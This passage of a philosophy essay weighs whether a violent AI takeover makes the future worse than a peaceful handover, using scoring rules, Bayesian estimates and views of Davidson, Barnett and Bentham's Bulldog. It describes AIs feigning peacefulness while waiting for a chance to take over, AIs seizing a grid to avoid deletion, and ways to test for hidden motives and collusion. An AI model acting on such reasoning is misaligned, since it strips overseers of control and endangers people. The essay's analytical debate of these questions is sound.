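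Life can be worse in a conquered country long afterwards, but usually because the conquest still has effects. Where the descendants of conquered people are poorer or sicker than their neighbours, or can't use land that their ancestors farmed, this harm to the living already lowers the rating, so nothing more needs to be subtracted for the past. England is a better test of whether the past matters in itself, because more than nine centuries after the Norman Conquest nobody can sort the population into conquerors and conquered. The AIs of 2400 are a better test still, since their lives are stipulated to be the same however their world began.

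Many people judge the justice of present arrangements partly by their history. They think, for example, that the descendants of dispossessed people have a claim to land or compensation even if they now live as well as anyone else. Nozick's theory supports such claims, and taken literally it might support an enormous number of them. The theory can justify only holdings that were justly acquired and transferred, and few pieces of land meet that condition if we go back far enough. This counts against the common objection, examined in *Inequality and Nozickian Historical Justice*, that the theory makes existing inequalities of wealth legitimate.

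A conquest most clearly lowers the rating of a country's whole history. England's history would have been better if the Normans had not starved people in the north and everything since had gone equally well. It is harder to say whether it would also have been better if a failed harvest, rather than the Normans, had starved the same people. Some who say yes may mean only that the Normans' conduct was shameful. Shame attaches to the people who did wrong, and perhaps less clearly to those who profit from it. An English person can be ashamed of the Normans without thinking that English history contains any less good.

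Conquered peoples usually survive in part, and their descendants share in whatever comes later. Most people with English ancestry probably descend from both sides at Hastings, whereas none of the AIs of 2400 in the murdered world descends from a victim. The asteroid world has suffered the same loss, so it is a reason to regret what happened in both worlds, but not a reason to rank the murdered world below the other.

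### Five scoring rules

A numerical example shows how much these answers matter. Suppose a violent route leads to an end state worth 135 but does 5 units of harm on the way, so the whole world is worth 130. A peaceful route does no harm and leads to a world worth 100. The violent future must be worth more for the example to test anything, since few people would defend a massacre that also led to a worse result.

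We could score the two worlds by any of five rules: looking only at the end state, subtracting the harms, cutting the score by a percentage for wrongdoing, ranking every murderous route last, or keeping two separate scores. The table shows the percentage rule twice, with different cuts.

| Rule | Violent route | Peaceful route | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state only | 135 | 100 | Violent |
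| Subtract the harms | 130 | 100 | Violent |
| Cut the score by 20% for wrongdoing | 104 | 100 | Violent |
| Cut the score by 25% for wrongdoing | 97.5 | 100 | Peaceful |
| Rank every murderous route last | Last | First | Peaceful |
| Keep two scores | 130, with mass murder | 100, with no murder | Depends on the score |

Judging a whole world only by its end state leaves out far too much. It ignores both the crime of a violent takeover and the years of life its victims lost. A world whose humans had flourished for a million years would score the same as one whose humans had spent a million years in agony, as long as both ended the same way. Looking only at the end state does make sense for someone deciding which world to be born into in 2400.

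The total view fixes this by subtracting the harms, which makes the asteroid world and the murdered world exactly equal in value. Some current arguments for handing power to AI follow the same rule. A newsletter from the research organisation Forethought argues that the outcome could affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, so the harms of disenfranchising humans are unlikely to be great enough to make a handover undesirable. That arithmetic is reasonable if losing power is only a harm. It doesn't answer the objection that nobody may take that power without consent, because that objection is to the act itself and applies whatever the total.

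#### Cutting the score by a percentage

The percentage cut is the most natural way to express the view that murder taints whatever follows from it. G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so it is at least coherent to hold that happiness is worth less when it rests on a massacre. The violent route, worth 130 before the cut, falls below the peaceful route's 100 only if the cut is greater than 30 ÷ 130, or about 23%. A smaller cut reflects disapproval of the killing but doesn't change the ranking.

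How much the violent route's value must be cut for its history to rank the peaceful route first depends on the gap between the two futures. Suppose the peaceful route is worth 100. If the violent route were worth 101 before the cut, a 1% cut would reverse the ranking, but if it were worth 1,000, the cut would have to exceed 90%. No fixed percentage below 100 puts the peaceful route first in every case.

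The rule also fails for worlds that contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose a violent takeover leads to a world worth −100 and a peaceful one leads to a world worth −90, so the peaceful world is better. A 25% cut for wrongdoing raises the violent world's score from −100 to −75, which ranks it above the peaceful one.

One fix is to subtract 25% of the score's absolute value, so that −100 becomes −125. The penalty then lowers negative scores as well as positive ones, but a world worth exactly zero still loses nothing. The same massacre would leave the score unchanged if the good and bad in the resulting world cancelled out, and lower it enormously if the result was bliss, even though the killers did the same thing to the same people.

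The penalty also becomes implausibly large when the future is long. On Sagan's estimate of 5 × 10¹⁶ future life-years, a 25% cut removes 1.25 × 10¹⁶ of them, about 39,000 times what the victims lost. Divided among the victims, the wrong done to each would count as much as 39,000 accidental deaths that also took 40 years of life each, but hardly anyone would let that many people die in accidents to prevent one murder.

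We could instead subtract a fixed penalty for the wrong, in addition to the harm. In the example, any penalty above 30 would put the peaceful route first, and a fixed penalty lowers the value of good and bad worlds alike. But the penalty makes little difference when the future is vast. In the mass grave example, wrongdoing seemed to add no more than a tenth to the badness of the deaths. Even if the wrongdoing counted ten times as much as the deaths, the penalty would be 3.2 trillion life-years, or about 0.006% of Sagan's future. A penalty that fits how people compare murders with accidents is therefore too small to outweigh even a slightly better future. A penalty large enough to do so would make each murder implausibly bad.

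#### Ranking murderous routes last

Some people may think that no amount of later happiness can outweigh a massacre. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Brown quotes, describes how to build an absolute rule like this into a ranking of outcomes by giving the forbidden act a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. We would first rank worlds by whether they contain the massacre, then compare well-being only within each group.

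The murdered world then ranks below the asteroid world, and so does every other world that began with murder, however good its future. But the murdered world also ranks below a peaceful world in which all the successors are in agony for ten million years. If we knew only that one world had begun with a massacre and was now happy, and that another had begun peacefully and was now full of agony, very few of us would hope that ours was the second.

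It is also hard to say which routes involve enough murder to be ranked last. If a single murder is enough, almost every future from here is ranked last, because history is already full of murders. If the line is half of humanity, a takeover that kills 49% is not ranked last, and the rule gives infinite importance to the few extra deaths that would cross the line. The rule has even worse results under uncertainty. If avoiding a massacre always comes first, a policy that reduces the chance of one by one in a trillion is better than any alternative, no matter how much misery it causes.

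A constraint that forbids the AIs to kill people for the sake of a better future has most of this rule's appeal without these results. It doesn't require anyone to wish for the torture chamber.

#### Keeping two scores

The remaining rule records well-being and wrongdoing separately. The violent route gets 130 for the lives it contains and a mass murder on its record, and the peaceful route gets 100 and no wrongdoing. This is close to how people talk about England. They can say that life there is good now and that the Normans did terrible things, without subtracting one from the other.

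We need some care in making decisions from separate rankings of well-being and wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory with two rankings, one of how good an outcome is overall and one of how good it is for everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both. With one aspirin left, you may take it for your own severe headache, which is better overall, or give it to a stranger with a mild one, which is better for others. If the two rankings were well-being and wrongdoing instead, the theory would permit the AIs to kill everyone, because the massacre has more well-being and the peaceful route has less wrongdoing.

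Saying that the two worlds can't be compared doesn't let a consequentialist forbid the massacre. Brown imagines a guide who has promised to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes them to Salisbury Cathedral. The guide has kept the promise as long as no other sight is more impressive, even if nobody can say how the cathedral compares with Stonehenge. In the same way, if no alternative is better than the massacre, it is one of the best options, and a consequentialist has to allow it.

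The two scores can protect people only if the record of wrongs determines what the AIs may do and well-being guides them only among the remaining options. This is a constraint again, and the well-being score can still describe how good the successors' world would be. But the rule doesn't determine which world is better overall when the violent route is worth 130 and the peaceful one 100. It does settle the asteroid test, where the two worlds have equal well-being and only one has a murder on its record. Anyone who thinks that record matters at all to how good a world is should rank the asteroid world higher, without having to say by how much.

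## What the manner reveals about the successors

The five scoring rules compare worlds whose futures are already known. People living through a transition would know only how it was going, and would have to guess the successors' character from that evidence. That character may matter much more than the transition itself, because it could shape millions of years.

### From the takeover to the character of the AIs

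Suppose there is an even chance that any successors would care about others, including people and any minds they created. Suppose also that caring successors would take over violently 5% of the time, perhaps through panic or accident, and uncaring ones 50% of the time. These numbers are invented to show how the inference works. Out of 1,000 possible transitions, we would expect the following:

| | Violent | Peaceful | Total |
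|---|---|---|---|
| Successors care | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Successors don't care | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| All | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

Someone who learns that the transition was violent can ignore the 725 peaceful cases. Only 25 of the other 275 involve caring successors, so the chance that these ones care is about 9%. After a peaceful transition it is 475 out of 725, or about 66%. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

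P(care | violence) = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 9%

Violence is much stronger evidence that successors are uncaring than peace is that they are caring. Uncaring successors are ten times as likely as caring ones to be violent (50% against 5%), but caring successors are less than twice as likely as uncaring ones to be peaceful (95% against 50%).

If a future run by caring successors is worth 100 and one run by uncaring successors is worth 10, the expected value is about 18 after a violent takeover and 69 after a peaceful transition. This gap does not depend on the harm to the victims, so even someone who holds the total view has a strong reason to hope for a peaceful transition as long as the future is unknown.

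### When we already know how things turn out

We already know how the successors are doing in the matched worlds of 2400, so learning that one population began with a massacre can't lower our estimate of how well it is doing. A doctor's gloomy prognosis likewise gives us no reason to doubt a patient's health once we know the patient has recovered.

This may be hard to accept in practice. We have good reason to distrust killers in ordinary life, and the distrust may persist even in a thought experiment where everything turned out well. Suppose a reader gives 90% weight to the stipulated future, worth 100, and 10% to the ordinary expectations, which are 18 for the killing world and 69 for the dwindling world. The killing world then comes out at about 92 and the dwindling world at about 97. On Sagan's figures, the years of life destroyed by the massacre are worth less than a thousandth of a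 point on this scale. Even if the reader gave the ordinary expectations a weight of only one in a thousand, the gap between the two worlds would be about 80 times as large as the loss to the victims.

A strong preference for the dwindling world may therefore come largely from doubting the assumption that the successors' lives are good. One way to check is to change who inherits. Suppose the AIs that killed everyone all broke down within a year and unrelated AIs from the Moon took over the planet, so that the killers' character no longer affected the future. People whose preference for the dwindling world fades in this version were probably worried about the killers as heirs, while those whose preference stays just as strong seem to mind the massacre itself.

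The same doubt applies to the five-thousand-year-old mass grave. Hoping that the villagers died in a flood rather than a massacre seemed to show that wrongdoing makes a history worse in itself. But a massacre is also evidence of how readily people kill, so we may partly be hoping that our ancestors, and perhaps we, are less violent than we feared. This probably doesn't explain all of the hope, because one village is so little evidence about the whole species.

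In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines that scientists discover an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. His reason is the basic rights to life, liberty and property, but he adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace people by force.

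His remark about superiority could mean that willingness to kill is a sign of other faults, or that it is a serious fault in itself. Neither reading distinguishes between the matched worlds, because the heirs did not inherit any viciousness the killers of 2050 had. The appeal to rights still applies, since the victims had those rights whatever the aliens or AIs were like.

### Peaceful AIs that don't care and violent ones that do

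A peaceful transition is weaker evidence that AIs care about humans if uncaring AIs would also have good reasons to avoid violence. Matthew Barnett, who thinks a lawful transfer of power is probably good, argues that AIs might prefer one for selfish reasons. A rational AI would consider whether it could gain more by stealing everything than by trading, not just whether it could win a war.

Suppose an AI could get 95% of what it wants by trading within the law, and all of it by conquest. If it had a 90% chance of winning and would get nothing if it lost, trade would be better. A stronger AI might be 99% sure of winning, and war would then look better. But Barnett points out that the gains from conquest can shrink as conquest gets easier. If the stronger AI had also become so rich that people held only 0.5% of what it wanted, trade would give it 99.5%, so it would still do better to leave people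 alone. Its good behaviour would be real, but we could infer very little from it about whether the AI cared about people.

An AI may also behave peacefully because it has had no chance to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. An AI without that chance looks the same from outside as one that has the chance and declines it. An uncaring AI in this position might accept a vote, a contract or a supporting role and wait.

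We can also misjudge successors who take over violently. Suppose a government is about to delete ten million conscious AIs, and they shut down its power grid to save themselves, then take control of the country. People die in hospitals that lose electricity. Caring AIs might well do this, and so might caring humans in their place.

The table shows how each possibility changes the original calculation.

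| Assumption | Caring AIs that are violent | Uncaring AIs that are violent | Chance they care after violence | Chance they care after peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Force is costly, so uncaring AIs seldom use it | 5% | 10% | 33% | 51% |
| Only one AI in five gets an opportunity | 1% | 10% | 9% | 52% |
| Caring AIs often fight in self-defence | 25% | 50% | 33% | 60% |

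If AIs have strong practical reasons to avoid force, or few opportunities to use it, a peaceful transition is almost no evidence about which kind of AI succeeded us. If we start at 50%, the probability that the successors are the kind less prone to violence rises only to 51% or 52%. A lack of opportunity doesn't weaken the evidence from a violent takeover, because it makes violence less likely by the same proportion for both kinds of AI.

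Self-defence could explain a blackout, a short war or the capture of an army's weapons, but not the killing world, where the AIs also killed newborn babies and everyone who had campaigned on their behalf. For violence on that scale, the 5% figure for caring AIs should probably be much lower. Onlookers would also have to ask where the story of self-defence came from, since the winners control the records after a takeover.

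Peace is most informative about the AIs' values when they could easily have won a war, had a lot to gain from one and expected no consequences. If they held that much power for a century and still let people live as they liked, their restraint would be much harder to explain without supposing that they cared about people.

### Judging the AI that actually seized power

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do it. He expects AIs to be kinder than people on average, because developers can reward them for good behaviour far more consistently than evolution rewarded our ancestors. But he points out that, if a takeover has happened, we should judge the kind of AI that takes over rather than the average AI. We also know less about the values of future AIs than about human values,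 so the range of possible AIs is wider and the worst of them may be worse than the worst people.

Davidson then qualifies this argument. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it has scruples about cooperation, property, law and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its aims are. An agent with excellent aims and no scruples would also want to be in charge, to pursue those aims. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible (willing to let humans correct it), but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

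A violent takeover is stronger evidence that an AI lacks scruples than that it doesn't care. Suppose half of 1,000 AIs care, and developers fail to instil scruples in 20% of the caring ones and 40% of the uncaring ones. If all the AIs without scruples seize power and the others never do, 100 caring and 200 uncaring AIs take over. Learning that an AI took over then lowers the chance that it has scruples from 70% to zero, but the chance that it cares only from 50% to 33%. If the failure rate were the same in both groups, we would learn nothing from a takeover about whether the AI cared.

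His argument is about the seizure of power, and what the AI does afterwards is further evidence about the AI. A caring AI without scruples might take over the hospitals to cure people, but it would seldom have a reason to kill the patients. The exception is a traditional utilitarian AI that would kill them to make room for happier beings.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* warns that even a takeover that killed few people would disempower humanity and would probably make the future much less good. A star-faring AI could spare people without caring much about them, because it would give up almost nothing by leaving them the Earth. It might still do something worthless with everything else.

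Some readers disputed Davidson's moderate conclusion in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that it holds only if it is easy to give AIs good values, because difficulty in doing so would make takeovers more likely and also worsen the values of the AIs that take over. Another noted that AI systems trained with rewards often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended. A third argued in the opposite direction, that the takeovers a little more safety work would have prevented are near misses, in which the AI probably keeps some human values.

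Davidson worries that training may reward future AIs much more for finishing tasks quickly and efficiently than for being kind. The resulting AIs might not be cruel, but they could waste large parts of the future on projects with no value to anyone.

### Time to notice a mistake

A slow transition lets people collect more evidence while they can still act on it. People don't yet know whether AI systems have experiences, for example, but they might by 2150. If the population had been dwindling for a century by then and the remaining people learned that their intended successors felt nothing, they could have larger families and keep the planet. If the AIs had killed everyone in 2050, the discovery would come too late, and there might be no conscious being left to make it.

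A long transition can matter a great deal even if people often miss the warning signs. In the original example, there is about a 34% chance that the successors don't care after a peaceful transition. If the transition is long enough for people to discover this and stop it half of the time, the chance that uncaring AIs end up in charge falls to 17%.

The AIs' conduct during a slow transition is also evidence of whether they care about people. Suppose AIs able to use violence have a 5% chance of using it in any given decade if they don't care and a 0.5% chance if they do. After 30 peaceful decades, the chance that they care rises from 50% to 80%. But the decades may not be independent evidence. An AI that is waiting until it no longer needs human technicians has the same reason to be patient in every decade, and people who had come to trust it would find out suddenly that it didn't care.

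A peaceful transition can be fast, and a violent one can be slow. Eight billion people could vote one afternoon for an immediate and permanent handover, leaving no time to notice that something had gone wrong, while a thirty-year war would give them plenty of time. Even a slow, peaceful transition helps only if people can still understand what is happening and do something about it, and gradual disempowerment weakens both abilities.

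One LessWrong commenter argues that if a tyrant left even some people alive under terrible conditions, life could later improve, but extinction would end that possibility. The commenter was comparing human rulers with AI ones, but the argument also favours forcible disempowerment over killing. AI rulers might come to regret a coup and restore self-government to the survivors, but they could do nothing for the victims of a massacre.

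### Killing one's makers as a precedent

The successors will probably build or train successors of their own. If they gained the Earth by killing less capable beings who were in the way, the next generation could do the same to them. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI with the power to replace humanity, offers reasons of this sort why sparing humans may be in the AI's own interest, but concedes that the AI may be able to refute them.

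After a violent takeover, new AIs could be trained on a history in which the strong killed the weak and prospered. Older AIs, expecting the new ones to follow that precedent, might attack first. A peaceful succession would leave tested ways of transferring power, such as pensions for the outgoing generation and land that the newcomers agreed not to take.

Suppose ten more generations of AIs follow, each replacing the last. If the violent precedent gives each replacement a 50% chance of being violent, another massacre is almost certain. If the peaceful precedent lowers that chance to 5%, the chance of at least one massacre is still 40%. These later massacres could be much larger than the first. Killing a trillion AIs with 40 good years ahead of each would destroy 40 trillion life-years, 125 times the loss in 2050, though on the total view equally happy newcomers could again make up for the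 loss.

Human history suggests that a violent takeover sets a real but limited precedent for others. In the year 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's own bodyguard, murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who was killed about nine weeks later. But the general who displaced him, Septimius Severus, disbanded the guard, rebuilt it with his own men and founded a dynasty. Those who seize power by force know how it is done, and they often work hard to stop others from doing the same. AI successors might do so by refusing ever to build anything more capable than themselves, which would protect them but might also deprive them of a better future.

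Later AIs might also decide that a violent takeover from humans sets no precedent for how AIs should treat one another. Humans have driven many species to extinction without concluding that they may exterminate one another. The first successors could hope that their heirs would see them as fellow AIs and humans as something else. That hope would be weakest if the heirs surpassed them by as much as they had surpassed humans, because they had killed people for being that far behind.

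### What advocates ask of a successor

Dan Faggella defines a worthy successor mostly by the end state. In a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes it as an intelligence that "you would gladly prefer" over humanity to decide life's future. According to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* in Today's General Counsel, he looks for consciousness and autopoiesis (a system's capacity to keep generating itself, as a living cell does) in such an AI.

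An AI that had killed everyone could have both. Neither requires it to care about anyone else, so it might belong to either half of the successors in the Bayes example. "You would gladly prefer" sounds closer to a requirement about the route, but it concerns what people would think of the AI and doesn't require anyone to have asked them.

Chin and colleagues note that some successionists, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people while remaining open to their replacement. Faggella told Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that a worthy successor won't appear automatically if companies rush to build the first thing that resembles strong AI, and that coordination is needed to prevent a reckless race. He sorts opinions about the future on a grid. One axis covers people's goals, from preserving humanity as it is to going beyond it, and the other covers how to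 reach them, from tight control through international cooperation to no regulation. He places himself at the going-beyond end of the first axis but in the middle of the second.

He worries that the race leaves too little time and evidence, which makes it more likely that an unworthy AI will take over. He hopes humans will get "a delightful bowing out". The best he can imagine is that people's minds would run on a small piece of the successor's hardware and enjoy what felt like a trillion years of bliss, until the successor found a better use for the hardware. He calls this charity, and his hope for humans depends on it, but an AI could meet his two criteria, being conscious and self-generating, without being charitable.

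In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) prefers Faggella's worthy successor to permanent human rule but sets stricter conditions. Before handing over most important decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. The AIs should be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons and otherwise consistent in what they want. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make and have already done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company.

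These conditions require people to gather evidence before the transition, while they can still refuse. The essay's proposals for checking hidden motives also apply to the problem of opportunity. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the AIs could have misbehaved, or examining their internal workings to learn what they want. Another proposal is to require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, while independent investigators check for collusion.

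Bentham's Bulldog is confident that people will eventually know whether AIs are safe, because in 500 years we will either have found out or be dead. This assumes that misaligned AIs would kill or disempower people if they could. As the Barnett example shows, AIs that don't care about people might do better by trading with them, so people could be alive and comfortable in 500 years without having learned what the AIs wanted.

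Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that a future without moral guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best. The life-years lost in a massacre are tiny by comparison, but what the massacre revealed about the AIs' values could matter a great deal.

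The essay gives less intrinsic weight to how the succession happens. Bentham's Bulldog would prefer a gradual transfer, perhaps one in which AIs gain political rights, and suggests that people could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens beyond it. But Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it leads to. On that view, it is hard to explain what would be wrong with a coup by AIs that had passed every test, except that the coup would cast doubt on the test results.

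Davidson's distinction shows why this case matters. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs with good characters that think for themselves rather than simply follow rules, and expects them to be honourable as well as wise. But an AI that revised its morality might also revise its scruples and conclude that every year of human control was a catastrophe it had a duty to end. An AI that stayed within fixed limits would be less likely to reach that conclusion, but might also be less able to correct the moral errors that Bentham's Bulldog most fears.

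Bentham's Bulldog proposes that an early handover include a legal procedure, something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take power back. If people sometimes used it, the procedure would also be a continuing test of the AIs' character. People could take back control of one city's water supply or one court for a year, even if the AIs ran it better. Giving up control promptly and teaching people how to run the service would be better evidence of good character than a promise to do so.
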